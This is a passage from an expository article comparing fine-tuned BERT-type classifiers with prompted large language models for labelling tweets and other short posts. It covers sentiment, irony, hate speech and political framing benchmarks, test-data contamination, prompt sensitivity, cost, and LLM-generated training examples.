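| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On all three tasks, the edited examples lowered the score on data from the same source and raised it on data from a new one, as one would expect if BERT relied less on cues that work in only one dataset. The sentiment classifier learned from film reviews and was tested on tweets as the new source, so the method can help with short posts. However, the gains on new data were only 2 points for sentiment and 3 for hate speech, and the classifiers for sexism and hate speech still did much worse on new data.

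*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers one reason why the gains may be limited. Several words in a text may be relevant to its label, but people making the smallest edit that changes the label usually alter only one or two of them. The classifier can then learn to depend on those words and neglect the others.

The edits can also create new cue words. If editors keep replacing "females" to make sentences harmless, the word itself becomes a sign of sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) later found in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* that classifiers trained on edited examples gave more false alarms on posts with gender or identity words. The problem was worst when the edits changed those words directly. Mixing in other kinds of edits, such as adding a negation, reduced it.

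## Large language models on the same posts

Researchers who rebalance or edit training data still have to label posts and fine-tune a classifier. A large language model (LLM), such as the models behind ChatGPT, can label a post from written instructions alone. The best LLMs now recognise irony in tweets very well without task-specific training, but fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers still outperform LLMs on many tasks where the labels follow rules specific to one project.

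### Labelling from instructions

An LLM is a transformer like BERT, but in pretraining it learns to predict the next token of a text instead of tokens hidden within it. To get a label, a user writes a prompt containing an instruction, the post and the allowed labels. The LLM continues the prompt, and a program looks for the label in the continuation.

*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) uses another method for LLMs, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and takes the most probable one as the label. For example, if the model is prompted with the GPU post and gives "negative" a probability of 0.62, "positive" 0.21 and "neutral" 0.09, with the rest spread over other words, the label is "negative".

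In zero-shot labelling, the prompt gives an LLM instructions but no labelled examples. Few-shot labelling adds a few examples to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights. A fine-tuned classifier learns what "negative" means from thousands of labelled tweets, while an LLM relies on the word itself, the rest of the prompt and its pretraining.

LLMs are pretrained on far more text than BERT was, and usually on more recent text, which should help with some causes of error. For example, they are more likely to correctly interpret posts in which "no cap" only adds emphasis, "delta" means a virus or *Birthday Girl* is a film.

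Other causes of mislabelling still affect LLMs. If the prompt leaves out the message being replied to, a reply like "Found the short guy!" remains ambiguous. An LLM also can't reliably predict which way a close vote among five labellers went.

### GPT-3.5 against a fine-tuned model in 2023

Antypas and colleagues tested five LLMs on SuperTweetEval, including GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the scores. The table compares GPT-3.5 with TimeLM-large, their best fine-tuned model, on the six labelling tasks for which they report LLM scores. (They also tried emoji prediction, but their first experiments failed.)

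| Task | TimeLM-large, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, up to five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and definition | 85.3 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| Hate speech | 82.5 | 63.4 | 57.9 |
| Word meaning | 68.4 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Topic | 58.8 | 54.8 | 48.3 |
| Emotion | 58.5 | 45.2 | 51.6 |
| Sentiment | 54.7 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

GPT-3.5 came closest on word meaning, where it was 0.1 points behind when the prompt contained examples. It was furthest behind on hate speech, where the task also requires naming the group under attack. Examples in the prompt lowered its score on three of the six tasks. This may be partly because prompts were limited to five examples, too few to illustrate all 19 topics or all eight hate-speech labels.

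Antypas and colleagues also grouped the tasks by type, such as those with several labels per tweet or those about a named target. TimeLM-large beat GPT-3.5 in every group on which they ran both. They didn't run TimeLM on the two text-generation tasks, answering and writing questions. On those, FLAN-T5, a fine-tuned text-generating model, averaged 55.1 and GPT-3.5 averaged 51.9, although GPT-3.5 was better at answering questions.

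### Irony and sarcasm in 2026

Newer LLMs do much better on irony. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested nine LLMs on two sets of tweets between December 2025 and February 2026, without giving them examples. One is TweetEval's irony test set of 784 tweets. The other, iSarcasmEval, contains 1,400 tweets that their writers marked as sarcastic or not.

The researchers wanted to know whether it helps to have an LLM write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps with mathematics, but it isn't obvious that it helps a reader notice sarcasm. They compared direct answers with six kinds of reasoning. The table shows macro-F1 for the five larger models with direct answers and with long reasoning, which allowed up to 2,048 tokens per answer:

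| Model | Irony, direct | Irony, long reasoning | Sarcasm, direct | Sarcasm, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 79.0 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 56.4 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 64.0 |

Long reasoning helped GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on both sets and slightly hurt the other two models. The models with the weakest direct answers improved the most.

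Without any training on the task, GPT-5.2 scored higher on irony than all the fine-tuned models mentioned so far. RoBERTa-base scored 59.7 in 2020, and BERTweet scored 74.6 or 82.1, depending on who tested it. The comparison is rough because those figures are F1 scores for the ironic label alone.

GPT-5.2's accuracy with direct answers was only slightly lower on the sarcasm tweets (82.8 percent) than on irony (85.4 percent). Its macro-F1 was lower on sarcasm mainly because one label seems to be much rarer in that set.

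The smaller LLMs were far less reliable. Gemma-3-4B labeled 28.6 percent of the sarcasm tweets correctly when it answered directly, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing, presumably because it gave most tweets the rarer label. Tree of thoughts, a method that explores several partial lines of reasoning and continues the most promising, raised the irony score of another small model, Qwen3-8B, from 44.0 to 78.7.

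The same method lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 82.8 to 48.0 on sorting news stories into four subjects, where the label depends on plain content. Simpler forms of reasoning changed the larger models' scores on news, questions and film reviews by only a few points in either direction. So reasoning can help with a tweet that means the opposite of what it says, but it adds little when a few words are enough to determine the label.

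### Surface patterns against knowledge

Irony may suit LLMs because recognising it takes a general understanding of what people mean. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, tried to find out which tasks suit which kind of model. They fine-tuned BERT and three relatives on 70 percent of each of six datasets and compared them with two uses of an LLM. In one, the LLM answered directly. In the other, they trained a small classifier on the LLM's internal vectors, using the same labelled examples. The LLMs were Qwen2.5-7B for Chinese and Llama-3-8B for English. These are the F1 scores:

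| Dataset | BERT, fine-tuned | LLM, direct answer | Classifier on the LLM's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 88.3 | 65.9 | 82.1 |
| The same, with emoji replacing words | 84.9 | 61.5 | 78.5 |
| The same, with words that sound alike | 82.3 | 59.3 | 76.4 |
| Legal text in source code | 93.4 | 81.7 | 92.4 |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 96.3 | 99.7 |
| False statements | 63.9 | 86.2 | 90.0 |

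Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT-type models are better when the label depends on surface patterns. People who disguise hate speech substitute emoji or sound-alike words in regular ways, and BERT can learn these patterns from examples. LLMs are better when the label depends on knowledge. Recognising a false statement requires factual knowledge, and BERT can't learn all the necessary facts from a few thousand examples.

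The third column suggests that the distinction is only part of the explanation. On ordinary Chinese hate speech, BERT beat the LLM's direct answers by 22 points, but training a small classifier on the LLM's vectors closed 16 points of that gap. Most of the gap therefore came from having labelled examples rather than from the difference between the models. The LLMs were also small. GPT-4o scored 79.6 on ordinary hate speech, according to results the researchers quote from an earlier paper, which closes about half to two thirds of the gap between the small LLM and BERT. None of the six datasets is a standard tweet collection.

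### Politicians' tweets

An LLM with broad knowledge can still misapply a project's labels. In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026), Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues wanted to sort 1.68 million tweets by US senators using the political scientist John Kingdon's theory, which separates talk about problems from talk about solutions. Two political scientists labelled about 4,000 of the tweets as problem, solution or other, and agreed on 90 percent.

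On 499 test tweets, BERTweet fine-tuned on the experts' labels classified about 80 percent correctly. The LLM, which the paper calls GPT-4.0, classified 65.8 percent correctly. Asking it for a brief explanation with each label made it less accurate.

The prompt probably explains part of the gap. The experts' third category mostly contained birthday messages, greetings and notes about meetings, but the prompt called it "political" and described it as tweets that are political in nature. About 40 percent of the tweets the experts labelled were in this category, and a birthday greeting fits none of the labels the LLM could choose from. The experts also counted "SNAP funding needs to be increased" (SNAP is a food-aid programme) as a problem, but someone with only the prompt's one-line definitions could easily call it a solution.

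The LLM's published macro-F1 of 0.481 understates its performance. If the test tweets have roughly the same mix of labels as the training tweets, a macro-F1 that low is incompatible with the reported weighted F1 of 0.648. The two figures would be consistent if the software had averaged over a fourth, empty label, perhaps one for answers it couldn't read. The macro-F1 over the three real labels would then be about 0.64, still well below BERTweet's 0.80.

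### Trust, sociability and competence

In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) gave LLMs much fuller instructions, close to those the human labellers received. Each of the 1,633 items in their dataset pairs a post with a target person or group, such as Hillary Clinton or religious people. Four to seven people rated how trustworthy, sociable and competent the post makes the target seem, from −3 to +3, and the average rating became the label.

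The researchers fine-tuned BERTweet on 60 percent of the pairs and tested it on about 330. They gave the LLMs no examples. The table shows the percentage of ratings each model got exactly right, with the percentage that were at most one step off in brackets.

| Dimension | Agreement among people (alpha) | BERTweet, fine-tuned | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.60 | 35 (83) | 43 (91) | 41 (87) |
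| Sociability | 0.50 | 46 (88) | 44 (92) | 31 (83) |
| Competence | 0.30 | 36 (86) | 34 (80) | 28 (73) |

The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o on all three dimensions. When the researchers reduced the scale to low, neutral and high, GPT-4o did better than BERTweet on trust (86 percent against 79) but worse on competence (63 percent against 74).

BERTweet's advantage was largest where people agreed least. This would make sense if people understand "competence" in different ways, because a fine-tuned model can learn how this group of labellers used the word on average, while an LLM has to rely on its own interpretation. However, three dimensions are too few to establish the pattern. With 330 test posts, gaps of two or three points can also be due to chance.

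Accuracy also overstates BERTweet's performance a little. With three labels, its F1 score for trust was 0.59, far below its accuracy of 0.79, while GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.86. BERTweet probably almost never predicted "neutral", which applied to only 6 percent of the posts.

### Other recent comparisons

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two approaches on Reddit replies to misinformation. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 and DistilBERT reached 0.59. Both beat every model used without fine-tuning, mostly because they did better on replies labeled "belief".

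*Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible* (2026) tests models on Chinese posts that lead readers to compare themselves with others. Fine-tuned Chinese BERT models learned to recognise the direction of the comparison, but prompted LLMs were unreliable, and several labelled such posts neutral.

The results are mixed. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs without task training were competitive with models fine-tuned on texts about depression. Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison on social-science tasks was close to an even split.

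Nearly all of these comparisons cover models that newer ones have since replaced. Results for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 are weak evidence of how well current LLMs handle irony. On other tasks, a newer model may not do better, as GPT-5.2's scores on sociability and competence show.

### Test tweets in the training data

LLM developers rarely publish a full list of their training texts, so an LLM may have been trained on the test posts. Antypas and colleagues warn of this with GPT-3.5, and Melnyk and colleagues think it very likely that their LLM had been trained on the senators' tweets, perhaps along with news reports describing them. Aarab avoided models whose developers list the test datasets as training material, but couldn't rule out undocumented overlap.

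Such overlap would normally raise an LLM's score, so it casts doubt on the tests that LLMs win and makes their losses more convincing. GPT-5.2's irony result is the most open to doubt, because the test tweets have been public since 2018 and an LLM could have learned from the originals with the hashtag #irony still attached. Loureiro and colleagues suspect the same leak in BERTweet.

A fair test of an LLM needs newly labeled tweets posted after its training data ends. These tweets would also show how well the LLM handles recent language.

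### Prompts and local rules

An LLM's score depends on the wording of the prompt, so a low score may reflect a poor prompt. Adding detail to the prompt doesn't always raise the score. When Ayesh and colleagues added five labelled examples to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy at classifying trust with three labels fell from 86 to 77 percent. They reviewed 102 cases in which examples had caused errors by GPT-4o or Qwen2.5, and found that the models often defaulted to "neutral" or took sarcasm literally.

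Researchers can try many prompts and keep the best, but they need labelled posts to compare them. If they compare prompts on the test posts, the best prompt's score will be too high.

Even a good prompt may not convey all of a group of labellers' habits. Guo and colleagues also tested LLMs on TREC, a set of short questions classified by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-5.2 got 93.0 percent right when it answered directly and 94.4 percent when it reasoned at length. In Karl and Scherp's tests, BERT had reached 99.4 percent and even the much simpler WideMLP 97.0 percent. The questions are easy to understand, so the LLM's errors probably come from borderline cases that the dataset's creators settled by convention.

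People have the same difficulty. In *Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts*, Neumann, Lange and colleagues (2025) asked three non-native English speakers to label short texts with any of five emotions. Their F1 scores against the dataset's labels were between 0.55 and 0.61, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached 0.77. The classifier probably scored higher because it had learned from 2,768 examples how this dataset uses labels such as "fear", which applied to 58 percent of the texts, and not because it understands emotions better than people do.

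### Hate speech among ordinary tweets

Most test sets contain a far higher share of hateful posts than Twitter does. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* uses a sample of 540,000 tweets that represents one full day in September 2022, and 0.29 percent of them were hateful.

With such a rare label, even a low false-alarm rate greatly lowers precision. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. Among a million tweets, it would flag 2,320 of the 2,900 hateful ones and 9,971 non-hateful ones, so its precision would be 19 percent.

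GPT-5.1, tested without examples, found a large share of the hateful tweets only with very low precision. The fine-tuned models were no better for automatic labeling. Their false alarms were often offensive tweets that attacked no protected group, tweets that quoted hate, or tweets whose meaning depended on context.

The fine-tuned models have one practical advantage over GPT-5.1, which gave only a yes or a no. They give every tweet a score, so moderators can start with the highest. On average across languages, half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores. Moderators who read only that top 3.2 percent would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at random. A researcher could also ask an LLM for a score, but the experiment doesn't show how well this would work.

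### Cost and speed

BERT-base has about 110 million weights, and even a small LLM such as Qwen2.5-7B has about 65 times as many. BERT also produces its label in a single pass, while an LLM writes its answer token by token.

Reasoning greatly increases the number of tokens a model uses. The efficiency figures that Guo and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.2 used about 93 tokens per irony tweet for a direct answer, including the prompt, and about 390 with long reasoning. Its best score on irony, 88.8, came from a method that combines several lines of reasoning in a graph. This method used about 1,800 tokens per tweet, 19 times as many as a direct answer, and scored 2.9 points higher. At the same rates, labelling the senators' 1.68 million tweets would take about 156 million tokens with direct answers and 3 billion with the graph method.

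Putting many posts into one prompt could save money. Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, gave LLMs batches of 10 to 1,000 tweets from TweetEval and SuperTweetEval and asked questions such as what share of the tweets was neutral. The models, which included GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast, all ran without reasoning. They were good at detecting whether a label occurred and worse at counting. Beyond about 500 tweets, the open models got much worse on every kind of question, and the commercial ones also struggled with numbers. The experiment didn't test whether the models labelled each tweet correctly, but it suggests that large batches are risky.

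Fine-tuning requires a labelled training set. Melnyk and colleagues needed two experts to label thousands of tweets before BERTweet could label the rest. An LLM is therefore often cheaper overall for a few thousand posts, but for millions of posts, labelling a training set adds little to the cost per post. With either method, someone has to label a few hundred posts to find out how often the model is wrong.

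Some models that take less compute than LLMs also need no labelled examples. Aarab compared 38 models on 22 datasets, some of them short social-media posts. LLMs with 4 to 12 billion weights reached an average macro-F1 of up to 0.67. A reranker, a model built to score how well a document matches a search query, reached 0.72 by scoring how well each label matched the text. Embedding models, which turn the text and the labels into vectors and pick the closest label, offered the best balance of accuracy and speed.

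### Training examples written by an LLM

An LLM can also help a small classifier by writing extra training examples. The classifier stays fast, and the LLM is needed only once.

Neumann and colleagues started with 2,768 emotion texts, which average about 15 words. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples and had it write 11,684 new labelled texts. They then added a third, two thirds or all of the new texts to the training data of BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large version. The new texts made rare labels more common. Anger, for example, rose from 12 to 19 percent of the texts.

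With all the new examples, F1 rose by only 0.01 on average. RoBERTa-base gained the most, from 0.711 to 0.749, while BERT-base fell from 0.677 to 0.666. RoBERTa-large, the best model, slipped from 0.770 to 0.767.

Even the average gain may be due to chance. All the accuracy figures in this comparison are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that the test used only 96 texts. If so, labeling one more text correctly raises accuracy by about one percentage point.

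The method also had weaknesses that a later attempt could avoid. The researchers didn't filter the new texts, and they cut many of them into two or three pieces to match the length of the originals. If a text expressed fear in its first half and sadness in its second, and both halves kept both labels, each half would have one wrong label. GPT-4o-mini had also learned the task from the same 2,768 examples, so it could vary the wording but add little new information about how the labellers judged difficult cases.

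Real posts can also serve as extra examples. Melnyk and colleagues had BERTweet label the senators' unlabelled tweets, then added the ones it was most confident about to its training data. The best version used 192 of these tweets and labelled 81.6 percent of the test tweets correctly, compared with 79 to 81 percent without them. Adding more tweets, which BERTweet was less confident about, made the classifier slightly worse.
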